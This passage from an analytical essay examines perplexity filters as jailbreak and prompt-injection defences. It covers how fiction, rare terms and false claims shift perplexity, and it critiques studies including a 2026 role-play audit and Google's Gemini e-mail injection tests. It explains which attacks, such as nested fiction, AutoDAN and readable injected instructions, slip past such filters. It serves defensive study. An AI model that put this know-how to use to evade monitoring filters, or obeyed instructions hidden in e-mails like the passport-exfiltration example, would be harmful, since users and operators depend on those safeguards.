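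Suppose that at every step three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.15, with the remaining 0.1 spread evenly over 1,000 other tokens. A writer who chose tokens at these rates would produce text with a perplexity of about 6.7. A program that chose only among the three common tokens, in the same proportions, would produce text with a perplexity of about 3.0. This comparison assumes that the same model writes and scores the text. A different scoring model would assign different probabilities, so the gap could be much smaller.

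### Stories by people and stories by models

Published figures for GPT-2 show the expected difference, but they don't come from a matched comparison. Shen and colleagues report a mean perplexity of 28.1 for children's stories written by GPT-4o and 26.7 for those by Llama 3.3 70B. Each model wrote ten stories for each of 129 reading lessons. Both means are lower than the 35.6 Mao and colleagues obtained for the human-written Reddit stories.

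The two sets of stories differ in much more than authorship. The children's stories ran to between 50 and 350 words and had to give practice in particular sounds, while the Reddit writers could address adults and use any vocabulary. Simple words probably lower the perplexity of the children's stories, and the restriction to certain sounds may raise it. Mao and colleagues also scored each story together with its writing prompt. A fair test would give people and models the same premises and length limits and score all the stories with one reference model.

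The model-written stories also varied widely in perplexity, with the fine-tuned models' means ranging from 14.6 to 31.7. The highest was above GPT-4o's mean and close to the figure for the Reddit stories. The lowest came from a training method that rewarded low perplexity as one of five measures of quality. Knowing that a language model wrote a story is therefore not enough to predict its perplexity with any precision.

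Llama 3.3 often reused the same characters and places, such as Sam, Pam, pigs and a farm. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between its stories for the same lesson was 0.62, compared with 0.09 for GPT-4o. Yet the two models' stories had almost the same mean perplexity. Because GPT-2 scored each story separately, a repeated name could lower perplexity only when the earlier mention was in the same story.

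These mean perplexities are all far below the thresholds of 400 and 1,000 that Alon and Kamfonas tested with GPT-2. Raising a story's perplexity from 35.6 to 400 would take an extra 2.4 nats per token, or about three and a half doublings. In tests on other models, the contradictions in the Mary stories roughly doubled the perplexity of a single sentence. A filter set to catch gibberish would therefore pass most stories of ordinary length, whether or not they are coherent.

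### A short question with a story premise

Someone might write, "You are Orlo, keeper of the lighthouse on Tesh. What do gulls eat?" or describe the lighthouse, the sea and Orlo's daily work for several paragraphs before asking about the gulls. The short version could well have the higher perplexity, even though the premise and the question are the same.

The short version uses two unfamiliar names only once each. It switches from role-play to question after one sentence, so the break affects a large share of the text. Its opening words have almost no context, and only the lighthouse hints at birds or the sea before the question. In the long version, the names recur, the harbour makes the gulls less surprising, and most of the prompt is predictable narrative.

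Shen and colleagues' short stories fit this explanation, as do the short, high-scoring messages that Alon and Kamfonas found among their honest prompts. Neither group compared the same premise at different lengths, so the size of the effect is unknown. The long version could also score higher than the short one if it kept adding new characters and changing the subject. The score of a sub-query sent as a separate message would also depend on whether the filter includes the earlier conversation as context.

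### Honest writers and the same signals

Fiction writers produce improbable text on purpose. De Langis and colleagues note that unexpected events often make a story good, and some evidence suggests that readers prefer less predictable stories. *StoryER* (Chen, Vo and colleagues, 2022) compared perplexity with readers' ratings of 200 human-written stories from Reddit's writing prompts and 200 from a forum for short scary stories.

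If the signs in the paper's table refer to perplexity itself, higher perplexity went with higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.18 for the general stories and 0.41 for the scary ones. In pairs of stories written for the same prompt, the more popular story had the higher perplexity 62 per cent of the time. Among machine-written stories that readers had judged for coherence, the correlation between perplexity and coherence was −0.70, so high perplexity can come from a broken plot as well as from a good twist.

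A novelist might paste a chapter about an invented city into a chatbot and ask for a title. That prompt contains new names, surprising events and a shift from story to request. A jailbreak prompt that uses fictional framing may have the same features, so a lower perplexity threshold would tend to catch both.

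## What an uncommon fact adds to the score

A rare name or technical term can raise a prompt's perplexity even without a story around it. An attacker who splits a request into short questions about uncommon facts would send such prompts, but so would people with specialised jobs or unusual illnesses. The effect on the score depends on the prompt's length, how the tokeniser splits the term, and the reference model.

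### Why rare words have high surprisal

A language model learns its probabilities from its training text, so it usually gives a low probability to words that are rare in that text. In *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, Momen and Zarrieß (2026) compared surprisal with word frequency as predictors of how novel readers find a metaphor. They used eight sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, at 154 stages of training, and frequency was the better predictor. They suggest that some effects attributed to a word's predictability in context may come from its frequency instead.

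Frequency explains only part of a word's surprisal, which also depends on context. For 225 Spanish nouns, *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) reports correlations between frequency and surprisal of −0.20 to −0.38, depending on the model and the surrounding text. A correlation of −1 would mean that the rarer of two nouns always had the higher surprisal. Children learn all of these nouns, so the sample probably contains few rare words, which would weaken the correlation.

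Splitting a rare word into several tokens raises its total surprisal. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, found that the rarest words had the highest surprisal even in untrained models. An untrained model with 50,000 possible tokens gives each one a surprisal of about 10.8 nats, so a four-token word has a total surprisal of about 43.3 nats.

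In a trained model, the first token of a split word usually has the highest surprisal. Creo, Cerezo-Costas and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Local*, point out that the rest of a word is easier to predict once the model has its beginning. The later tokens can therefore lower the sentence's average surprisal. Suppose a rare word has a surprisal of 12 nats in a sentence whose other twenty tokens average 3.0. As a single token, it raises the sentence's perplexity from 20 to 31. If the tokeniser splits it into four tokens that still total 12 nats, the average remains 3.0 and the perplexity stays at 20. To avoid this distortion, Creo and colleagues score each word by its most surprising token.

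### The same name in a question and in a story

Suppose a question contains twenty ordinary tokens with an average surprisal of 3.0 nats. Someone adds a rare name of four tokens, with surprisals of 13, 6, 3 and 2 nats, or 24 in all. The table shows the effect of adding the name to the question and to a 400-token story that averages 2.5 nats per token. All the figures are invented.

| Text scored | Average surprisal (nats) | Perplexity |
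|---|---|---|
| Question without the name | 3.0 | 20 |
| Question with the name | 3.5 | 33 |
| Ten-token window of the question, containing the name | 4.2 | 67 |
| Story without the name | 2.50 | 12.2 |
| Story with the name | 2.53 | 12.6 |

The name raises the question's perplexity by about 65 per cent and the story's by less than 4 per cent. Scoring the story in windows recovers most of the lost signal, since a ten-token window that includes the name scores 49. The score also depends on where the window starts. If a boundary falls just after the name's first token, the question is split into two windows that score 55 and 25, instead of one that scores 67.

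None of these scores is close to the thresholds of 400 and 1,000 that Alon and Kamfonas tested. The name averages 6 nats per token, so even a prompt made entirely of such names would score only about 403. A filter would need a much lower threshold to flag a prompt for one rare name, and many ordinary prompts would then exceed it.

### Famous and obscure names

In *TailNLG*, Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026) compared the perplexity of rare and well-known real names from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They called an entity rare if it had relatively few Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia page in only one of three languages. Their rare entities include the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel, and their well-known ones include London and Google. The rare names had higher perplexity when scored alone.

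They then had language models write sentences from short lists of facts about these entities. The table gives the average perplexity of these sentences for the larger model in each of three families.

| Model | English, rare | English, well known | Spanish, rare | Spanish, well known | Italian, rare | Italian, well known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 93 | 59 | 222 | 95 | 88 | 69 |
| Qwen-7B | 134 | 98 | 182 | 102 | 100 | 63 |
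| Gemma-12B | 330 | 397 | 611 | 927 | 425 | 1,068 |

With Llama and Qwen, the sentences about rare entities had 1.3 to 2.4 times the perplexity of the others. With Gemma the order was reversed in all three languages. (The paper's discussion gives the Gemma result the wrong way round, but its results section agrees with the table.)

The reversal suggests that not every reference model gives rare subjects a higher score. But the scoring model may not have caused the difference, because each model wrote its own sentences and Gemma may have phrased the facts differently. A cleaner test would have all three models score the same sentences.

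### Larger models predict rare words better

Oh and colleagues made that kind of comparison by running small and large versions of four model families on the same texts, which included stories, newspaper editorials, a novel, and short passages. They sorted the words into five groups by frequency. The larger models gave lower surprisal, and the gap was widest for the rarest fifth of the words.

Pythia models of all sizes first learned to predict frequent tokens, and size made little difference during roughly the first two billion tokens of training text. After that, the larger models kept improving on rare words while the smaller ones slowed down.

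Oh and colleagues also tested how the larger models predicted rare words better, by cutting the text before each rare word to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens. Surprisal rose in every model, but more in the larger ones, which had evidently been using the earlier text. The larger models still had lower surprisal with only nine tokens, so they had also learned stronger links between neighbouring words.

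A rare name can therefore raise perplexity sharply with one reference model and barely change it with another. Suppose the 24-nat name contributes only 12 nats on a larger model, and the question's other tokens average 2.7 nats instead of 3.0. The name then raises the question's perplexity from 14.9 to 15.6, an increase of 5 per cent instead of 65. An operator who moves to a larger reference model should get fewer false alarms on specialist vocabulary, but would also lose most of whatever signal rare knowledge provided.

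A person reading the prompt might still find the name strange. Oh and colleagues studied reading times. Surprisal from larger models predicts these less well because larger models predict rare words more accurately than people do. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of Chinese reading, cites earlier evidence that larger models also underestimate the time readers spend on names.

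### What models remember about rare subjects

Research on factual memory shows a similar pattern. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model, rose from 25 per cent to above 55 per cent as relevant documents increased from 10 to 10,000.

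To test whether the documents caused the difference in accuracy, researchers trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the first run. It changed little on questions that had few, because the first model had rarely answered those correctly either.

Accuracy is only indirect evidence about perplexity. The models in this study always chose the most probable next token, so a correct answer shows that each of its tokens ranked first, but a wrong answer does not show how improbable the right one was. A prompt filter scores the question, which usually leaves out the answer. For example, "Where was Dante born?" includes the name "Dante" but not the answer "Florence", so the filter does not score the answer. Rare knowledge therefore affects a question's score mainly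 through the terms the user has to type.

Later work has measured how model size and the frequency of a topic combine. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references existed and were relevant. They fitted this formula to 16 of the models:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

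P is the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values), in billions. S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in training text. σ converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. With these coefficients, making a model ten times larger improves recall about as much as having 1,600 times as many works on the topic. The fit explains 60 per cent of the variation, so the 1,600 figure is only rough. It applies to references and may not hold for other facts.

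Larger models recalled less-cited papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version. Recall of rare facts rises with model size so predictably that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses it to estimate the size of closed models.

Even large models still have this problem, though. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model that Smith and colleagues tested, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) also reports that models still fail on rare, specialised and cultural knowledge even as they grow. A larger reference model would therefore make many uncommon subjects easier to predict, but a few would probably remain hard to predict.

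*Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a way to reduce copyright risk by keeping a large model's output close to the predictions of a much smaller one. In a test on biographies, tighter limits made the text less accurate. Loosening the limit quickly restored accuracy for well-known people but helped less for obscure ones. A filter with a small reference model has a similar bias against correct but uncommon facts, since it gives a high score to whatever the small model predicts badly.

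### Rare truths and falsehoods

A false statement can also raise perplexity. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2021) began *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity* by scoring a few simple claims with the smallest GPT-2.

| Claim | Supported by evidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Beyoncé is a very famous singer (shortened) | Yes | 23.03 |
| Chicago is a city in the United States (shortened) | Yes | 43.92 |
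| Washing hands prevents the spread of diseases | Yes | 96.74 |
| Washing hands helps the spread of diseases | No | 201.10 |
| All dogs speak English fluently | No | 328.23 |

The paper contrasts the supported claim, which has a perplexity of 96.74, with the unsupported one at 328.23, but the sentences have different subjects and almost no words in common. The two claims about washing hands are a fairer comparison because they differ in a single word, and the false one has about twice the perplexity of the true one. However, the true claim about washing hands has about four times the perplexity of the true claim about Beyoncé, so subject and wording can affect perplexity more than truth does.

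In the main experiment, Lee and colleagues put a passage of evidence before each claim and computed perplexity over the claim alone. They used 2, 10 or 50 labelled claims to choose a threshold and classified every claim whose perplexity exceeded it as unsupported. The table gives accuracy with 50 labelled claims, and its last column shows the results without the evidence.

| Claims | Always choosing the commoner label | Smallest GPT-2, with evidence | Largest GPT-2, with evidence | Largest GPT-2, no evidence |
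|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical claims about Covid-19 | 58.7% | 74.7% | 78.2% | 73.4% |
| Covid-19 claims checked by journalists | 77.4% | 73.6% | 72.8% | 72.0% |
| FEVER, based on Wikipedia | 50.0% | 67.5% | 73.7% | 56.7% |

The method worked better than guessing on two of the three sets. On the journalists' set, always answering "unsupported" would have been more accurate. Lee and colleagues preferred a measure that gives equal weight to both labels, and by that measure perplexity did better on that set too.

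A jailbreak filter has no evidence to put before the prompt, so the relevant results are those without evidence, in the last column. On FEVER, by far the largest set, accuracy without evidence was less than seven points above chance. On the medical claims it was still 73.4 per cent, although GPT-2 predates Covid-19. General medical knowledge may explain this, or the myths may have used more unusual wording than the facts.

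Even with evidence, perplexity was unreliable on negated claims. When Lee and colleagues added negated versions of the medical claims, such as changing "is" to "is not", accuracy with two labelled examples fell from 66.8 to 53.0 per cent. The labels also don't exactly separate true claims from false ones, because the evidence neither confirmed nor refuted half of FEVER's unsupported claims, and some of those could be true.

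Creo and colleagues tried to separate unfamiliar truths from errors by comparing several models. In their example, someone names Philip II as the last Habsburg king of Spain, but the correct answer is Charles II. The correct name can also have high perplexity, so a high score alone is not enough to identify the mistake. They therefore looked for words that were much harder to predict for a model trained on Spanish than for models trained on other languages.

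In tests in 14 languages, the words the method marked overlapped with those human annotators marked by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Marking every word as an error would have scored about the same, and other methods reached about 0.6. Creo and colleagues also list obscure statements as a weakness of their method, and those are the statements it would most need to handle if used in a filter.

### Counting word pairs

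Neither a rare truth nor a falsehood comes with an explanation of its score. A language model's probabilities come from billions of parameters, and a filter can report which token had high surprisal but not why. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, compute perplexity from counts instead. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, program code and other text. The probability of a token depends only on the one before it:

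P(next | previous) = count(previous, next) / count(previous)

The filter adds 1 to the count of every possible pair of adjacent tokens, because a pair that never occurred would otherwise have zero probability and make the perplexity infinite. It then moves an eight-token window along the prompt and computes perplexity over the seven pairs inside it.

The eight words "the cook stored the smoked quinces in jars" give the following pairs. The probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token for simplicity.

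| Pair | Probability | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| the cook | 0.0005 | 7.60 |
| cook stored | 0.0002 | 8.52 |
| stored the | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| the smoked | 0.0001 | 9.21 |
| smoked quinces | 0.00001 | 11.51 |
| quinces in | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| in jars | 0.0002 | 8.52 |

The average is 7.34 nats, which gives a perplexity of about 1,540. "Smoked quinces" contributes the most, and anyone can see why by looking up its count. The score is high for such a plain sentence because one previous token helps little in predicting the next, so scores from this model are not comparable with those from GPT-2.

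Boreiko and colleagues set the threshold at 38,276, or an average of 10.55 nats per pair, so that 99.9 per cent of ordinary text left out of the counts would pass. A separate collection of varied instructions passed at about the same rate. With a limit this high, one unusual pair rarely gets a window flagged, because the other pairs have to be improbable too.

Unlike the AdvBench rule, this method needs no harmful requests for calibration, but it depends heavily on which text is counted. The filter rejected only one of 300 plain harmful requests in English, or 0.3 per cent. After Boreiko and colleagues translated the requests, it rejected 68.7 per cent in Finnish, 37.7 per cent in French and 29.0 per cent in German. The requests were equally harmful in Finnish, but Finnish word pairs were much rarer in a collection meant to be English.

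The rejection rate was 0.3 per cent for Japanese and zero for Korean and Chinese, even though an English collection should also lack text in these languages. One likely reason is that the tokeniser breaks their scripts into very small pieces, and pairs of these pieces recur often. Boreiko and colleagues recommend tokenisers suited to each language.

### Questions from chemists, historians and patients

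A chemist might ask why ferrocene is orange, a historian might ask who succeeded Cynewulf of Wessex, and a patient might ask how long the tiredness from long Covid usually lasts. All three questions contain terms that most prompts never mention. The patient's question has a further problem if the reference model is GPT-2, which predates the term "long Covid". A newer model would probably predict that term well, but might still give "Cynewulf" a high surprisal.

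Specialists also tend to leave out background that a colleague would know. Suppose the chemist's question has six ordinary tokens that average 4.5 nats, because they have little context, and a three-token technical term that adds 18 nats in total. The question's perplexity is about 148. If the chemist adds forty tokens of explanation at 3.0 nats each, the perplexity of the whole prompt falls to about 29, although the question is the same.

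A rare subject doesn't make a question strange or hard to understand. Kandpal and colleagues had people answer questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, where the models did worst. The researchers suggest this is because questions about rare subjects are more often simple requests for a fact, and the articles about them are shorter.

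Rare terms would be evidence of an attack only if attackers used them more often than other people do, and none of these studies measured that. Even a large difference might not help much. Suppose 20 per cent of attack prompts and 5 per cent of honest prompts contain a rare term, and one prompt in 1,000 is an attack. Among 100,000 prompts, 100 would be attacks, and a rare term would appear in 20 of those and in 4,995 honest prompts. A filter that flagged every prompt with a rare term would be right about once in 250 flags and would miss the other 80 attacks.

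An operator could try to protect specialists by using a reference model trained on their field. A model trained on chemistry papers would probably give the ferrocene question a lower score, but it would also lower the score of a dangerous question written in the same vocabulary.

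## A 2026 audit on role-play and hypothetical prompts

The measurements of stories and rare facts used mostly harmless text, so they can't show how well a filter detects a story written to attack a model. *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit published in August 2026, tested a perplexity filter on jailbreaks in fluent language, including role-plays and hypothetical scenarios, and the filter flagged none of them. The researchers conclude that these prompts are more predictable than ordinary traffic, so no threshold would make the filter useful. The experiment is good evidence that the filter failed, but it only weakly supports their explanation.

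### How the test worked

The researchers gathered 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub, Discord and academic papers, and wrote some themselves. The prompts average about 400 tokens, and nobody had tuned them against the filter. A separate part of the audit covers attacks spread over several messages.

The audit tested each prompt on six open-weight chat models, which anyone can download and run. The models have 14 to 35 billion parameters and ran on a local workstation, without the moderation that commercial providers add. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, classified the replies, and three people checked a subset of its classifications.

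The filter scored the prompts in ten-token windows at five thresholds (k = 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10). Before looking at the data, the researchers wrote down three results they expected if the filter's assumption failed: attack and harmless prompts would have overlapping or reversed perplexities, the filter would detect almost nothing at any threshold, and every successful jailbreak would pass.

Fixing a prediction in advance keeps researchers from fitting the explanation to the result, but this prediction was unlikely to fail. The paper defines a "semantic" jailbreak as fluent text with perplexity in the ordinary range, so a collection that meets this definition should pass a perplexity filter. The prediction could fail only if some prompts seemed fluent to the people who chose them but had high perplexity under the reference model.

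### The results

The perplexity test flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. A separate token-ratio rule stopped 803 records, or 26.8 per cent. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

| Chat model | No defence | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31B | 0 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B | 0 | 1.2 |
| Phi-4, 14B | 24 | 11.0 |
| Granite 4.1, 30B | 56 | 52.0 |
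| OLMo 3.1, 32B | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6, 35B | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 11.53 |

Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts with no defence in place, so the choice of chat model mattered far more than the filter.

The researchers produced the 3,000 records by scoring 600 conversations, 100 for each model, at five thresholds. The thresholds aren't independent tests, because a prompt below the lowest one is also below the rest. A prompt's perplexity doesn't depend on which chat model will answer it, so if one reference model did all the scoring, the experiment produced just 100 separate scores. The audit doesn't name the reference model, so each chat model may have scored its own prompts, which would give 600.

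A result of zero detections rules out more when it is based on more separate scores. By the Wilson interval, which the audit uses for its own percentages, zero detections in 3,000 independent trials would put the true detection rate below about 0.13 per cent, while zero in 100 would put it below about 3.7 per cent. Both limits are very low for a filter, but a filter with a rate near the second could still catch a few prompts in a larger collection.

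The 346 successes also count the same conversations several times. The percentages correspond to 25 records for Gemma, 6 for DeepSeek, 55 for Phi-4 and 260 for Granite, which must come from at least 70 conversations. Without a defence, 80 conversations succeeded. DeepSeek's six records are not a multiple of five, so at least one of its conversations counted as a success at some of the five thresholds but not at others. The token-ratio rule may have stopped it at the stricter settings.

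### Changes in the success rate

A filter that only blocks prompts cannot make a model answer one it would have refused. Yet with the filter, the jailbreak success rate rose from 0 to 5 per cent for Gemma and from 0 to 1.2 per cent for DeepSeek. *Breaking the Assumptions* lists both among the cases where a defence made a model less safe. The models more likely gave different replies in a second run, since chat models usually choose their words partly at random. The judge may also have rated similar replies differently.

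The same variation could also explain the drops on Phi-4 and Granite, since the perplexity test never triggered and so can't have caused them. If the two sets of 600 conversations were independent, a difference as large as the one between 13.33 and 11.53 per cent would occur by chance about one time in three.

The token-ratio rule might explain some of the drop. Without a defence, 80 attacks succeeded, all against Phi-4 and Granite. If the rule had stopped 26.8 per cent of them, about 59 would have remained, and the actual number was 63. But the audit doesn't explain how the rule works, and it lists the whole filter as a "token-ratio detector" in its settings, so it is hard to tell the rule apart from the rest of the filter.

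If the rule did stop a quarter of the attack prompts, it did better than perplexity. Its usefulness as a detector depends on how many harmless prompts it would stop, but the researchers scored none. A rule that flagged a quarter of all long prompts would have given the same result.

### The "inverted" boundary

The audit's case study on perplexity makes a stronger claim than the results table. It places the attack prompts at or below the harmless range and below the harmless average. It then argues that a threshold low enough to catch most of the attacks would also reject most harmless prompts. That would follow if the scores were as described, but the paper gives no perplexity figures for either group.

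Zero detections don't show how the attacks' perplexity scores compare with those of honest prompts. Suppose the threshold is 100 and honest prompts score between 10 and 30. The filter would detect nothing whether the attacks scored between 5 and 9 (an inversion), between 10 and 30 (an overlap), or between 40 and 60. In the last case, a threshold of 35 would separate the two groups perfectly.

The meaning of the five thresholds is also unclear. If k were an ordinary perplexity, a limit of 2 would flag nearly every prompt, because even fluent prose has ten-token stretches that score well above 2. So k is presumably a multiple of some baseline, which the audit doesn't specify.

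The baseline is unlikely to be the prompt's own average perplexity. At k = 2, a window would exceed the threshold if its tokens averaged just 0.69 nats more surprisal than the prompt as a whole. If single-token surprisals have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the averages of ten-token windows have a standard deviation of about 0.95 nats, and nearly a quarter of the windows would exceed that threshold by chance. A 400-token prompt contains 40 such windows, so the filter would have flagged almost every prompt. Either the baseline was much higher or the program did something else. In both cases, readers can't tell whether the attack prompts fell just short of the lowest threshold or far below it.

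The result may describe well-known prompts better than new ones, and it could reverse for new ones. Many of the prompts tested had circulated on public websites, and a recent reference model may have seen some of them in training, which would make them easier to predict than newly written jailbreaks.

If jailbreak prompts really did score lower than harmless ones, that would also hurt perplexity filtering less than the audit suggests, because an operator could flag low scores instead of high ones, much as NVIDIA's check for long, fluent text does. Overlapping scores are a bigger problem, because then neither high nor low scores help much in telling jailbreaks from harmless prompts.

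### Two tests from 2024 with nested fiction

Two papers compared their own defences with a perplexity filter on several attacks, including DeepInception, a published attack that places a request inside several layers of fiction. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that makes refusals more likely as the model begins its reply. *HSF* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained a small classifier on a chat model's internal activity. Both papers are about two years older than the audit, but they report the filter's effect on each attack separately.

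Alon and Kamfonas had used GPT-2 as the reference model, but Qian and colleagues used Llama2-7b-chat. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a rule they credit to Xu and colleagues. The table compares the success rates (%) of nested fiction and optimised suffixes.

| Paper and chat model | Nested fiction, no filter | Nested fiction, filter | Suffixes, no filter | Suffixes, filter |
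|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, Vicuna-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Xu and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 10 | 10 | 32 | 0 |
| Qian and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 67 | 67 | 80 | 0 |
| Qian and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 44 | 44 | 38 | 0 |

The filter stopped every suffix attack that would have succeeded but made no difference to the nested-story attacks. Each paper also tested four other attacks that do not add an optimised suffix, and their success rates stayed the same to the percentage point on both models. But in the audit, success rates changed by up to 13 points even though the perplexity test had no effect.

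The success rates depend heavily on how each paper judged success. Xu and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, while Qian and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 because they had found keyword matching unreliable. This may be one reason the same attack on Llama 2 succeeded 10 per cent of the time in one paper and 44 per cent in the other.

A reply that isn't a refusal also isn't necessarily very harmful. On Vicuna, nested fiction and optimised suffixes both had a success rate of 100 per cent. When GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm), those to the suffixes averaged 4.7 and those to nested fiction 3.62. The 100 per cent for nested fiction therefore probably overstates how much usable material it produced. The comparison with and without the filter is more reliable, since the same judge rated both.

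The AdvBench threshold favours long, fluent prompts, so although these tests show that a filter calibrated that way misses nested fiction, a different perplexity threshold might catch it.

### Lower thresholds

The best defense of the filter is that its designers set these thresholds to catch gibberish. A story with a perplexity of 40 passes a limit of 400, but a limit below 40 would catch it. The lower limit would help if most harmless prompts scored below 40.

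In *A Hybrid Perplexity-MAS Framework for Proactive Jailbreak Attack Detection*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used Llama-2-7B-chat to measure the perplexity of 75 harmless and 75 malicious prompts from WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset. The harmless prompts scored between 2.1 and 27.3. Their perplexity filter flagged 53 of the malicious prompts (70.7 per cent) and none of the harmless ones. The paper doesn't state the threshold, but it must have been at or above 27.3.

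The result is less encouraging for fiction. A request for a film scene scored 24.28 and passed. The three flagged prompts printed in the paper are direct requests without a story, with scores between 94 and 120. Short requests tend to score high anyway, and a chat model is supposed to refuse openly harmful ones without a filter.

WildJailbreak contains both plain and disguised requests, and Wang and colleagues give one detection rate for the whole set, so the 70.7 per cent may come largely from plain requests. Even with no false alarms among 75 prompts, the actual false positive rate could still be almost 5 per cent.

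Calibration matters for some readable attacks. AutoDAN, which uses an automated search to produce natural-sounding text, passed the filter in both 2024 papers, but *LatentBreak* (2025) reports that it almost never succeeded against a filter that used ten-token windows and had a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent. AutoDAN's text comes from a search, though, so a story written by a person may not contain similarly improbable stretches.

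*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on thresholds. It proposes a detector based on the chat model's confidence in the first token of its reply and compares it with perplexity. The paper reports the area under the curve (AUC), which covers all thresholds at once. For a perplexity filter, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack has higher perplexity than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

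Perplexity detected AutoDAN prompts with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.82 across six chat models. For hand-written prompts that set a model's instructions against its safety training, a group that would normally include role-plays, the AUC was 0.49 to 0.53. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower AUC to the low perplexity of hand-written prompts.

These figures can be converted to detection rates by assuming that the average surprisals of attacks and honest prompts follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.80, a threshold that flags 10 per cent of honest prompts catches about 46 per cent of attacks, and one that flags 1 per cent catches about 13 per cent. With an AUC of 0.53, thresholds with the same false-alarm rates catch only about 12 and 1.3 per cent of attacks, so lowering the threshold adds false alarms almost as fast as detections.

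A threshold can still be useful when the AUC is near 0.5. The hand-written prompts in Chen and colleagues' study come from 28 different attacks, which they sorted into two groups. If a fifth of the prompts in a group scored above all the harmless ones and the rest scored slightly below average, the AUC could still be 0.53, yet a high threshold would catch that fifth without any false alarms. Lowering the threshold to catch the rest would work no better than chance. Separate results for each attack would show whether any kind of role-play scores unusually high.

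In the same study, an attack from another group almost always scored lower than the harmless prompts. That group exploits inputs that safety training covered poorly, such as encoded text. Perplexity had an AUC of 0.007 on this attack with Llama2-7B, so a rule that flagged low scores would have separated it from the harmless prompts almost perfectly. Chen and colleagues could establish this because they scored both the attacks and the harmless prompts. In the group closest to the audit's role-plays, the scores of their hand-written prompts overlapped with those of the harmless ones. This overlap supports the audit's view that a new threshold would help little, but not its claim that fluent attacks score below normal traffic.

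### A threshold for fiction

An operator might do better by comparing stories only with other stories. The system would first recognise a prompt as fiction, then apply a threshold based on harmless role-plays of similar length. This would keep long attacks from benefiting from a threshold set on one-sentence requests, and keep a novelist's prompt from seeming unusual because it was compared with small talk.

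None of these studies tested such a filter. Chen and colleagues took their harmless prompts from general datasets, not from fiction. WildJailbreak includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in form, which would make a better comparison, but Wang and colleagues report only the overall range of the harmless scores. A proper test would need many honest and malicious role-plays of similar length, with one reference model scoring them all.

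A threshold for fiction also works only if attack stories are much less predictable than honest ones. Suppose honest role-plays have an average surprisal of 3.0 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between prompts. A typical honest role-play then has a perplexity of about 20, and a threshold of 51 flags 1 per cent of honest role-plays. If attack role-plays average 3.2 nats with the same spread, a typical one has a perplexity of about 25, and the filter catches only 3.4 per cent of them. It would catch half only if a typical attack role-play had a perplexity of 51, about two and a half times that of a typical honest one. The contradictions in the Mary stories raised the perplexity of a single sentence by at most a factor of 2.2.

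## Google's e-mail test and the cost in false alarms

A filter's designer can fix the false positive rate first and accept the resulting detection rate. Google's researchers did this in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, which tests a perplexity filter on a problem related to jailbreaks. They wanted to protect users of Gemini, Google's chat model, from instructions that a stranger hides in an e-mail.

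### Instructions hidden in e-mails

In the test, a user asks Gemini to summarise the latest e-mail, which contains instructions to send the user's passport number to the attacker. The user is honest and the attacker controls only the e-mail, so the filter scores only the e-mail. Including the user's request and the earlier conversation would weaken the effect of an odd passage on the score.

The researchers chose the threshold so that the filter flagged no more than a set share of harmless e-mails, usually 1 per cent. To measure false alarms across their defences, they combined 1,000 spam messages with ten user requests. For a filter that doesn't take the request as input, these 10,000 combinations give only 1,000 separate scores.

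One of the attacks, Beam Search, adds a suffix of random tokens. Two others, Actor Critic and TAP, use a language model to write the instructions in readable prose. At the 1 per cent limit, the filter detected 75 per cent of the Beam Search e-mails on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68.75 per cent on the more capable Gemini 1.5 Pro. It detected none of the Actor Critic e-mails on either model, and none of the TAP e-mails on Pro. The best of several window sizes was 20 tokens, which gave a detection rate of 81 per cent with no false alarms, or 90.5 per cent with a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent.

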